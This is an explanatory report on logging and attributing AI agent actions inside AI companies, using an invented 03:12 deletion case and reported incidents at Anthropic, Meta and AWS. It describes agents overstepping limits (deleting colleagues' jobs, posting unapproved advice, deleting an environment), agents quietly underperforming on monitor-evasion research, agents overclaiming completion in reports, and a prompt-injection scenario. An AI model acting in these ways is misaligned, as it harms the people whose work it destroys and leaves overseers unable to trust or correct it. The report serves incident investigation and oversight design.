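# Logging and attribution of AI agent use inside AI companies

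## What a record of agent use contains and why investigators need it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. The companies that build these models also use them heavily. At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents write code, monitor training runs and repair broken research systems, often with the access rights of the employee who started them. Internal use also includes the training and testing of new models. When an agent deletes the wrong data or enters a system it should not have entered, investigators depend on the company's records to work out what happened.

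### How an employee's agent acts

Suppose an engineer wants to fix a test that keeps failing. She starts the agent in a terminal and types a sentence or two about what she wants. A program around the model, called the scaffolding, combines her words with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends both to the model. The model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which is a single request to run a command, read a file, open a page or use a service. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next tool call. This loop can repeat hundreds of times while the engineer is away. The transcript is the ordered record of the whole session, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results.

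An agent's commands usually run under the engineer's own login. If she can delete a shared folder, so can the agent, and the file server's log shows the same username in both cases. The damage can be mundane. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that altered the system until the computer no longer worked.

In October 2026 OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which took the number from a company post. The figure measures running time, not how much of the work was good. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Researchers don't start all of these agents themselves, because agents can launch subagents, which OpenAI's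 *Research acceleration* (2026) includes in its counts of simultaneous agents. Programmers are also no longer the only users. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that use of Codex, OpenAI's agent product, was nearly universal inside the company, including among legal staff. A single username in the logs at three in the morning may therefore represent half a dozen separate sessions running while the user is asleep.

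### Logging, monitoring and attribution

Logging means the company stores a record of the session. Monitoring means a person or another model reviews the agent's activity, live or afterwards (offline). Attribution means someone can link an action to the session in which it occurred, and to the person or team that launched that session.

A company can log, monitor or attribute agent activity without doing the other two, though people often confuse the three. It can store millions of transcripts that nobody opens, or run a live monitor that blocks dangerous commands but keeps no record. It can also hold a complete transcript without knowing whose it is. Figures for "coverage" are ambiguous because they can refer to the share of activity that a company logs or the share that it monitors.

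Both gaps can occur at once. Discussing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, ai.rud.is (2026) describes an employee whose AI use the company had neither logged nor covered with automated offline monitoring. A single setting can also cause both gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flag, meant only for internal use, that disabled both the filters on contractors' chats and the filters' logging.

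If a company logged a session but nobody looked at it, staff can still review it months later, perhaps with a better model or a more specific question, as long as the company's retention rules preserve the transcript. With unlogged use, where the company keeps no transcript, staff have nothing to review. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a limit on all investigation after the fact, because investigators have to start from the surviving record and cannot add fields that nobody captured.

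They do describe a partial workaround. In their tracing method, each agent's choice of words carries a faint statistical pattern, and an auditor with the right key can estimate which agent wrote which passage. When all identifiers were removed, the method credited text to the right agent 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, against at most 4.2% for the alternatives they tested. It is still wrong about three times in four. The company also has to build in the pattern beforehand, and the method needs text that an agent wrote, so it is little use for investigating a deleted folder.

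*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a conventional application ties each logged change to an authenticated session, and each session to a user who logged in at a definite time. Attribution is harder when an agent uses an engineer's login, because investigators can trace a change to her but can't tell which of her agent sessions made it, or whether she made it herself. If many people or agents share one password or key, investigators can't even trace the change to her. The same paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The survey covers organizations in general, not AI companies specifically, and the paper cautions that the sample may not be representative.

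### The four questions of an investigation

An investigator has to find out what happened, which session did it, who launched that session and with what instructions, and why the agent acted as it did.

The best source for what happened is the system log, which the affected machine or service keeps independently of the agent. The tool calls in the transcript fill in the rest if they are detailed enough. Nian and colleagues distinguish actions that merely appear in a log from actions that an auditor can reconstruct. If the entry for a database call omits the query and the data returned, it shows little more than that the call took place. Missing steps cause a similar problem. In another of their examples, an agent looks up customer records and sends an email. A policy check may have blocked a first version of the email, after which the agent changed the wording and a human approved the second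 attempt. If the log omits these steps, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them.

Investigators can answer the second question with a session identifier, as long as the system log records it with each command. To answer the third, they need a record of the launch and the full text of the instructions. Where agents start other agents, they also need a record of every link in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of who is accountable when one agent deletes a file at another's request. It recommends logging every such handover with the caller's identity, the task, the authorization, the time and the outcome.

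The last question is the hardest, and answering it is what makes an investigation a root-cause analysis rather than a chronology. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent: its training, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes only visible behaviour and does not imply that the model thinks like a person. To tell these causes apart, they call for an activity log, the stored record of all inputs and outputs of the agent and its components. The user's prompt and any outside material are evidence only about contextual factors, while the agent's reasoning and actions are evidence about all three groups.

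EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories explain what happened, but not whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests or distinguished them and complied anyway. These two defects probably need different repairs. To determine which occurred, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, none of which is public.

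A single action can also need two explanations. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that cancels a flight reservation. The agent based its decision to cancel on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but it took the reservation number from the customer's original request. When an agent deletes a folder, an investigator likewise has to ask both why it deleted anything and why it deleted that folder.

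### An invented example: the deletion at 03:12

The following case is invented. At 03:12 one night, 340 folders of experiment results disappear from a shared file server. The deletion took place under an engineer's account. She had left three agents running, one of them with the job of freeing disk space. There are four candidate explanations:

- **Human error.** The engineer ran or scheduled the deletion herself, or named the wrong folder in her instructions.
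- **Ambiguous instruction.** She asked the agent to "clear out the old runs", and it treated anything older than a week as old.
- **Model misbehaviour.** She asked for a list of candidates and told the agent to delete nothing. It deleted them anyway.
- **Malicious text in a file.** The agent opened a notes file in which somebody had planted a line telling AI agents to wipe the directory, an attack known as prompt injection.

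The company holds five records: the file server's system log; a session identifier on every command; the instructions; the tool calls with their results, including the text of every file the agent read; and the model version and settings. With all five, the case is fairly tractable. Removing one record at a time, with the other four in place, shows what each contributes.

Without the system log, the transcript still contains a delete command and a message reporting success, but investigators have no evidence from outside the agent's session to confirm which folders were deleted or that no other command touched them. If the agent's command covered 300 folders and 340 are missing, the engineer could have deleted the other 40 by mistake.

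Without the session identifier, the server's log has only a username and a time. An investigator can try to match the time against the three transcripts, and if only one of them contains a deletion at 03:12, that is decent evidence. The matching fails if two agents ran the same clean-up script, or if the command came from a scheduled job that either the engineer or an agent could have set up hours earlier. The investigator then can't distinguish human error from the other three explanations.

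If the instructions are missing from the record, an investigator can follow the agent step by step to the deletion and still not know whether it disobeyed. The same tool calls could follow a request that named the wrong folder, a vague request or an outright prohibition, so the investigator can't distinguish human error from ambiguity or misbehaviour. Planted text would still appear in the tool results, but without the instructions the investigator couldn't tell whether that text led to the deletion or the user had already asked for it.

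If the tool calls and results are missing, the investigator knows only what was requested, which model ran and which folders are gone. They can't tell whether the agent misbehaved or followed malicious text, because the only evidence that would distinguish the two was a line in a file the agent read. That file may also be gone, since it may have been in one of the 340 deleted folders. A log that keeps the calls but drops the results is nearly as incomplete, because it shows that the agent opened the notes file but not what was in it.

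Investigators need the model version and settings to work out why an agent acted as it did. Suppose the transcript contains both a clear prohibition and a planted line. To find out whether the line caused the deletion or the model would have deleted the folders anyway, investigators can rerun the session with and without the line. They need to run each version several times because the same input can produce different behaviour. Ezell and colleagues list the same model version and runtime environment among the things such a reconstruction may require. Without them, investigators would be testing a different model and couldn't separate misbehaviour from the effect of malicious text, even with a complete transcript. The settings can also reveal human error. If the engineer had switched off a confirmation step before deletions, that would be part of the explanation.

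### Why the agent's own account is not enough

Asking the agent what happened is no substitute for a record, because once a session has closed, a language model retains nothing of it beyond the text that somebody saved. A fresh session asked about 03:12 can work only from what the engineer pastes in, and may well produce a fluent explanation of events it has no access to. If the original session is still open, the agent can draw on its earlier tool calls and may give a useful answer, but in that case the record exists and the investigator can read it directly.

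The reports that agents write when they finish a task leave out much of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Summaries are meant to omit some detail, and the first figure can understate coverage because it matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all fifteen files" counts once. A more worrying result for investigators is that the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Sessions that end in an incident are likely to involve large departures.

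Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how many claims were false, because their automatic checker failed its own test. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder found unsupported by the log. This is a reason not to give the job to another model without checking its verdicts.

Other studies do find false claims in agents' reports. In *AgentSWE* (2026), nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine said the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that such admissions are more trustworthy than claims of completion. One agent reported that its final program worked on both test cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which studied failures that users reported outside the laboratory,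 classed 10.3% of them as cases in which an agent misstated its own actions.

When an agent uses subagents, the account that reaches the engineer may also be second-hand. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Agents sometimes correct a claim when a user challenges it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which an agent conceded, after such a challenge, that its claim was wrong or unsupported. But the admission is also generated text, so investigators need to check it against the log as much as the original claim.

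A model's chain of thought is better evidence than an account it gives afterwards, because the model wrote it before acting. But the chain of thought is also the model's own text, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process behind its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in the reasoning agents record about themselves. It still argues for keeping these records, comparing them to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported but which auditors rely on. It also proposes checking the recorded reasoning against the agent's actions, for example by checking whether an agent that wrote that it was ruling out a network-address fault ran any network-address tests.

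The agent's reasoning seems best used as a source of leads, which the tool calls can confirm or refute because the scaffolding records them as they happen and the agent does not write that record. In the 03:12 case, reasoning that mentioned an order in the notes file would lead the investigator to check that file. If the file is gone and nobody logged its contents, the only evidence of the planted order is the agent's own reasoning, and the order may never have existed.

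## Anthropic's deleted jobs: an incident involving an employee whose AI use was not logged

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a real case much like the invented deletion at 03:12. An agent had deleted many jobs on one of the company's computing clusters, and nobody could look up why because Anthropic had no record of the session. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers its models pose, describes the case in a part on safety process failures, under section 5.2.5, "An instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

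On a cluster, a job is a program that someone submits to a scheduler, which runs it when machines are free. A job might be a training run or a batch of tests. Deleting a running job stops it and loses any unsaved results.

### What happened on the cluster

The fullest published summary of the section is on ai.rud.is. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use, and its automated offline monitoring did not cover it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the task involved starting further agents. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the main agent launched these sub-agents with --dangerously-skip-permissions. This setting lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run commands without asking the user to approve them. Monitoring did not cover the sub-agents either,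 and one of them deleted the jobs.

Anthropic learned of the agents because of the deletion. According to thezvi, it then shut down the agent responsible, which suggests the agent was still running when someone noticed the loss.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but admits it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same document, also attributes the uncertainty about the agent's intent to missing execution logs.

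thezvi describes the employee's AI use only as unmonitored, while ai.rud.is describes it as both unlogged and unmonitored. The second description fits better, because staff evidently had no transcript to open once the jobs disappeared. The missing log also looks unusual for Anthropic, which says in a passage thezvi quotes that it excludes some non-coding use from offline monitoring but still logs most of it.

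None of the three commentaries gives the date, the model, the number of jobs deleted or the time between the deletion and its discovery. They also don't report whose work it was or whether anyone recovered it. At least some of the jobs can't have been the agent's own, since otherwise there would have been no mistake to explain, but they could have belonged to colleagues, other agents or the same employee. The commentaries describe the task only as "open-ended" and don't explain why this employee's use wasn't logged.

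### The four questions applied

Anthropic knows that an agent deleted the jobs, and it may know exactly which ones. Schedulers ordinarily record each job's owner, start time and end time, and many also record which account cancelled a job. These records are the obvious substitute for a transcript, but the commentaries don't mention whether investigators used them.

It would not show what else the agent did. Colleagues notice when their jobs vanish, but they are much less likely to notice that an agent has read a confidential file or changed a setting. On a cluster with very sensitive resources, such actions are arguably a bigger worry than the lost jobs, and detecting them would require separate logs of file access and configuration changes. The commentaries don't mention a search of such logs.

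Anthropic attributes the deletion to a sub-agent, not to the main agent or the employee. The commentaries contain no explanation of how it reached that conclusion. The scheduler's list would not have been enough to identify the sub-agent if all the agents ran under the employee's login. Staff may have identified it from the processes still running on the cluster. A running session also holds the text of its own recent steps, so saving that text before the shutdown might have provided a partial transcript.

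Anthropic knows which employee launched the main agent, but at least three sets of instructions were involved. The legacy instructions probably survived, because such text is usually kept in a file that agents read at the start of each session, and Anthropic was able to identify it as the source of the permission setting. The employee's own request may survive in memory, or in a terminal window if it was still open. The third set is what the main agent told the sub-agent to do. Without a transcript, these instructions are the hardest to recover, because no human wrote them and possibly no human read them. The sub-agent was following them when it deleted the jobs.

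Anthropic has only a belief about why the agent acted as it did. That belief may be well founded, but the commentaries don't give the evidence for it. Outside reviewers could not easily improve on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the report.

### The explanations that stayed open

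Anthropic's preferred explanation is plausible. Such a mistake could happen when a sub-agent tries to clear away its failed jobs. It might query the scheduler for every job under the employee's username and treat them all as its own, or delete every job whose name begins with "test" when half the team uses the same prefix.

Other accounts also fit the known facts. The main agent might have told the sub-agent to clear the queue, in which case the error was in the main agent's instruction. The employee's request might have been vague enough to be read as asking for the queue to be cleared. Or the sub-agent might have seen that the jobs belonged to other people and deleted them anyway, to free machines for its own work. Text planted in a file could also have caused the deletion, though the commentaries neither suggest this nor rule it out.

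Whether the deletion was a mistake or deliberate also matters for Anthropic's risk assessment. Anthropic's definition of misalignment, as thezvi reproduces it, covers processing that could affect the model's output and that "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would call unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave). An honest mistake does not count. So if the sub-agent confused its own jobs with somebody else's, the incident is a reliability problem and falls outside the report's first threat model. If it knowingly destroyed colleagues' work, the incident is evidence about known misalignment, and one of the main claims in Anthropic's report is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. One deleted batch of jobs would hardly overturn that claim,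 but a deliberate deletion should count as some evidence against it, and at present nobody can tell whether this one was deliberate.

There is a case for not relying too heavily on this distinction. Nate Soares, as relayed by thezvi, observed that an AI can do harm without being misaligned under the definition, for instance by being sloppy about starting sub-agents. That describes this incident fairly well. The main agent apparently followed old instructions and launched agents that could act without approval, which led to the loss regardless of what the sub-agent intended.

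The distinction matters for repairing the model, though. If the agent was confused about which jobs were its own, engineers can tag each job with the session that created it, have the scheduler stop agents from deleting jobs from other sessions, and train the model to check ownership first. If the agent knew the jobs weren't its own and deleted them anyway, the tags would protect the scheduler, but the model could still do the same with other shared resources. Anthropic would then need to test whether the model takes what it needs from other users when a task gives it a reason to. If the main agent's handover was at fault, Anthropic would need to work on how models delegate.

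Anthropic could still set up a practice cluster with jobs from several owners, give the same model a similar task, and count how often its sub-agents delete too much. The experimenters would have to guess at the original instructions, and the results would show what the model tends to do but not what happened in the original session.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes another incident in the same part of the report, in which investigators had the agents' reasoning to work from. Anthropic had set several Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the task amounted to optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but it decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and it recorded this decision in a notebook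 that all the agents shared. Other agents then did the same. The automated scores stayed normal, and three days passed before someone wondered about the slow progress and opened the notebook.

Anthropic was slow to notice that problem too, but once somebody looked, they found the reason in the agents' own words, and people could debate what it meant. Anthropic found the quiet withholding of effort troubling. thezvi attributed it to a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, and doubted that it was a failure of alignment. People can't debate the deleted jobs in the same way because the employee's AI use wasn't logged.

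### What the employee did wrong, if anything

The published facts don't establish how much blame belongs to the employee who ran unrestricted agents on a sensitive cluster. The permission setting came from legacy instructions. If the employee wrote those instructions or knew about them, launching an open-ended task on that cluster was careless. If they came from a shared file that the employee had never opened, the fault lies with whoever should have maintained the file, and a reprimand would not prevent the same problem for the next person who inherits it.

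The commentaries don't establish why the employee's AI use was not logged. The employee may have switched logging off, used a tool that had never been connected to it, or held a role that was exempt. Switching it off would call for a different response from the other two. If the role was exempt, the company would have to reconsider its decision to allow the exemption.

The wording of the employee's request also matters. If the employee wrote "keep the cluster busy with these experiments and clean up after yourself", the request was reasonable, and the lesson would be to name the jobs the agent may touch. The lesson would be different if the employee wrote "clear whatever is in the way". A manager who has only the employee's recollection might give the right advice, but would be guessing how much the wording contributed to the deletions.

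### How often this happens

One known incident is weak evidence of how often unlogged agents wrongly delete jobs, partly because Anthropic found this one through a deletion large enough for people to notice. Jobs on a big cluster often fail for ordinary reasons, so the owner of a single missing job may simply resubmit it. Suppose, for illustration, that unlogged agents wrongly deleted jobs on 50 occasions in a year, and that only two of these were large enough to cause an inquiry. The company would know about those two and, with no transcripts to search, would have little chance of finding the other 48.

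Counting the report's entries doesn't give the total number of failures either. thezvi notes that Anthropic presents its list as a representative sample, and *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* mentions that the company fully redacted one entry.

The evaluation group METR maintains the most relevant outside collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and updates it as it finds new cases. Of the incidents listed, 25 combine overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none did an agent effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them "if applied". This is an encouraging sign that agents are not yet good at hiding what they do, but Anthropic had not applied such monitoring in the case of the deleted jobs. That case would also be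 hard to place in the catalogue, because METR scores overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and nobody can establish what this agent knew without a transcript.

Opportunities for such accidents are probably increasing. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It argues that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a single failure could do keeps growing. If both claims hold, the total harm could rise or fall.

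Anthropic can partly estimate how often agents delete jobs they did not create. It can count the logged sessions in which this happened and divide by the number of logged sessions in which an agent deleted any job. The result would apply to unlogged use only if the two kinds of use are alike, and they may not be, since these sub-agents ran without approval steps and most logged ones may have had them.

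### Whether system logs and the employee's memory were enough

A sceptic could reasonably ask what a transcript would have added. The scheduler has a record of which jobs disappeared, the employee knows what the task was, and the legacy instructions are still available. Anthropic found the dangerous setting and introduced a control that stops agents from skipping permissions, which works whatever the agent's motive. On this view, curiosity about the motive doesn't justify storing every session of every employee.

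The sceptic is mostly right about getting the cluster running again, because owners can resubmit lost jobs without knowing why they were deleted. System logs can also provide some evidence about motive. If the deleted jobs were exactly those under one username or matching one name pattern, that would suggest an overbroad command. If the agent had deleted only other people's large jobs, and its own jobs had started on the freed machines a minute later, the innocent explanation would be much less plausible.

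But these are only probabilities. An agent that believes every "test" job is its own and an agent that doesn't care whose they are can issue the same command, and the scheduler would record the same line for both. The employee can't fill the gap, having seen at most the first request and not what the main agent passed on. The best evidence against the sceptic is that Anthropic still can't confirm its explanation, even though it presumably had access to the scheduler's records and could interview the employee.

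A transcript might not have settled the matter either, because the written reasoning of Anthropic's models may be unreliable. According to the same report, some of their chains of thought accidentally reached the stage of training that calculates rewards, which can teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader. By the figures thezvi quotes, this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and between 0.2% and 1.4% for three Opus models. Anthropic believes the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

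Investigators would not have had to trust the reasoning, however. If the sub-agent listed the cluster's jobs before deleting them, the transcript would contain the exact list it received. A column of owners' names would mean that the agent had the information it needed and either overlooked or ignored it. Without that column, a mistake would be far more likely, and the first repair should be to the tool. The transcript would also contain the main agent's exact instructions to the sub-agent. A scheduler's log would probably include neither the list nor the instructions.

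A much smaller record would have helped with some of this. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends adding a few lines to the script that starts an agent, so that it writes the task's identifier, launch settings and target paths to an append-only file. If the main agent had started its sub-agents through such a script, investigators would know which sub-agent ran with which settings, though not why the jobs were deleted.

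### What Anthropic changed afterwards

The change most closely tied to the incident is a set of blocking controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks these would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. However, the controls do not keep records of AI use. An agent that keeps its approval steps can still delete the wrong jobs if the user approves the command without reading it, and if that user's AI use is not logged, investigators will again be missing those records.

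Anthropic acknowledged that, at the time of the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees, or all usage on clusters with very sensitive resources, but wrote that it was "making efforts to improve on this front". About two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, and that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. That post mainly concerns a series of cybersecurity incidents, so it is probably not a response to the deleted jobs, but both measures are relevant to what went wrong. Offline monitoring needs stored activity to review, so extending it should also mean fewer sessions without any record, though some internal use is still not covered.

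Anthropic's broadest commitment on logging is an older plan in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. thezvi quotes the plan's goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would keep logs of "all critical AI development activities" and use AI to analyse them. The company plans to reach this state by the time its models can automate AI research to a specified degree. An open-ended agent task on a highly sensitive cluster would presumably count as critical. thezvi judges that Anthropic is not close to completing the full list of safeguards that includes this goal. None of the three commentaries mentions a promise to log every employee's agent use before models reach that level of capability.

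## Meta and Amazon: agents acting with an engineer's access

Anthropic had no transcript of the session that deleted its jobs. Meta and Amazon at least knew which employees were involved in their incidents, and the dispute was over whether those employees or an agent had caused the harm.

### An agent's answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer gave the question to an in-house agent to analyse, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on an incident report and internal messages. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, and then for about two hours engineers could open company and user data they had no permission to see. Futurism reported that Meta gave the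 incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson said that the agent had made no technical changes itself, and that the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report listed further, unspecified issues that led to the breach. Weak access controls are an obvious candidate, since one employee's change shouldn't ordinarily open that much data to colleagues, but the coverage doesn't confirm this.

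The system log for the exposed data presumably records which employee made the change. It probably contains nothing about the agent's advice, so an investigator who started there would see what looked like an ordinary human mistake. Limiting what the agent could change would not have helped. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, points out that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.

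"Without approval" can mean several things. The agent may have skipped a confirmation step, or there may not have been one. The engineer may have asked for a private analysis, or may have typed something like "see if you can help with this", in which case posting an answer was a fair reading of the request. The published accounts don't include the engineer's instructions or specify whether the agent posted under the engineer's account or its own.

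### Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of the systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines, settings and services on which a program runs. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

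Amazon replied the next day in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries. Amazon had already told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

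Both accounts can be true, because the newspaper's sources describe who chose the deletion, while Amazon describes why it was possible. Amazon's post does not address the claim that Kiro made the choice. Amazon's best argument is that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. That is a good reason to fix the role, but it doesn't show that an engineer sent to repair a fault would have deleted the whole environment.

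It is less clear whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and a spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that users configure which actions it can take. The engineer may have approved the deletion or told Kiro earlier to stop asking, or the default may not have applied. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which makes approval of the deletion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

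Employees also told the newspaper that another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been at the centre of an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon rather than in AWS.

Amazon's investigators may well have settled the question of approval in their internal postmortem on the December interruption. The public has only the word of interested parties, since Amazon sells the tool and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of it. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that a record which the same party writes, stores and displays is adequate for debugging but not for a dispute.

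### Why the system log names only the engineer

An agent's commands appear under the engineer's name because the agent uses her credential, secret data that her laptop receives when she signs in to a cloud service. The service checks the credential on each request and logs the account, action, time and network address. None of these shows whether she or the agent sent the request.

Goodman (2026), in *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol*, writes that coding assistants such as Kiro and Claude Code usually act with the developer's own access, using credentials from the developer's machine. Developers often let them use administrator or even production roles. Security software on the laptop is no better at telling the agent from the developer, because the agent runs inside processes that the developer started. The software company Elastic explains this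 in *13 million tool calls*, which describes its own staff's use of coding agents.

An investigator can sometimes guess from the timing of commands whether an engineer or an agent ran them. Nobody types forty commands in ten seconds, but an ordinary script can run them that fast, and a single deletion has no timing pattern to examine.

AWS's *Separate agent and human user permission*, which is guidance for its customers, says that reusing a person's credentials for an agent makes it "impossible to distinguish agent actions from human actions in audit logs". AWS rates the risk as high. The arrangement that Amazon's employees described to the Financial Times sounds much like this, although the guidance is undated and may be newer than the December interruption.

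The same gap also weakens Amazon's claim that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. To compare mistake rates with and without those tools, a company has to know which mistakes came from agents. Amazon may know this from other records, but the ordinary log of an engineer's account would not be enough.

Months before the December Kiro interruption, AWS's *Controlling AWS API Calls from Amazon Q Developer* (2025) described how Amazon Q Developer added an identifier to the commands it sent, so that customers could tell them from manual ones. The published accounts of the interruption don't mention whether Kiro's commands carried a similar identifier.

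Goodman describes a newer kind of mark, which appears when an agent reaches AWS through an intermediary server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In his sample log entry, the identity section still gives the developer's role, but a field called "invokedBy" names the intermediary. When AWS runs that server, the caller can't forge the mark, so a marked entry must have come through the intermediary. But the agent can avoid the mark by using the command line, which sends the request straight to AWS on the developer's credentials. An unmarked entry could therefore be the work of either the agent or the developer.

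### What would tell the two apart

The more reliable fix is to give the agent its own identity. The table shows how four increasingly complete logs would record the same hypothetical deletion.

| What the company records | Entry for the deletion | What an investigator still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's login | Engineer 17 deleted the billing environment | Whether she or an agent did it |
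| A separate agent identity | Coding agent, acting for engineer 17, deleted it | Which of her sessions did it |
| A session identifier as well | The same, in session 4F2 | Whether anyone approved it |
| The approval as well | The same, approved by engineer 22 at 14:01, with the text shown to her | Why the agent proposed it |

The second row depends on the distinction between impersonation and delegation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins. An agent that impersonates the engineer presents itself as her. With delegation, the agent's credential names both the agent and the person it acts for, so the service can log both. AWS's guidance recommends a separate role for each type of agent and a rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people. Without such a rule, an agent that finds the engineer's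 credential on her laptop can still act in her name.

The credential should also expire quickly. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu built, the platform checks what program is running and where, then issues a credential that lasts for minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that agents can't pass on, and raises the case of an agent that is still working after the user's session has ended. For example, an agent might schedule a clean-up job on Friday that runs on Sunday. Companies need to decide in advance whether the agent's authority then expires, transfers to someone else or needs renewal.

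If all coding agents shared one role, the engineer's three sessions would still look alike in the log. AWS therefore advises customers to put an agent identifier in the session name, which the log includes, and to add the parent agent's identifier when one agent starts another. Elastic instead used a short script that runs at every tool call in Cursor, a coding agent its staff use that can run an outside program at set points in its work. The script records the user, machine, agent, session identifier and command. In about two months it logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines.

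Elastic's record leaves out prompts and the model's responses. This made it easier to persuade staff to accept the scheme, but it means an investigator could find the session that ran a command without learning what the engineer had asked for. Developers with administrator rights can also remove the script. Elastic can notice when a machine stays active but its agent events stop, but it can't recover the missing events.

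An approval record has to include what the approver was told as well as what she decided. South describes a protocol in which the agent asks for permission through a separate channel, such as the user's phone, with a message explaining the proposed action, and the system logs the decision. If the agent's command deleted the billing environment, the approver has a good defence when the message read "repair the billing environment", but not when it read "delete the billing environment". South also warns that people who face thousands of such requests will approve them by reflex, so even a complete record is weak evidence that the approver understood what she was allowing.

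Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that every action in their system has to wait for a check, and that agents can't act at all when the checking service fails. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that such identity schemes were at an early stage and it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. Elastic's figures suggest that at least basic session logging is already practical for a company with hundreds of developers.

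### Who answers for the harm

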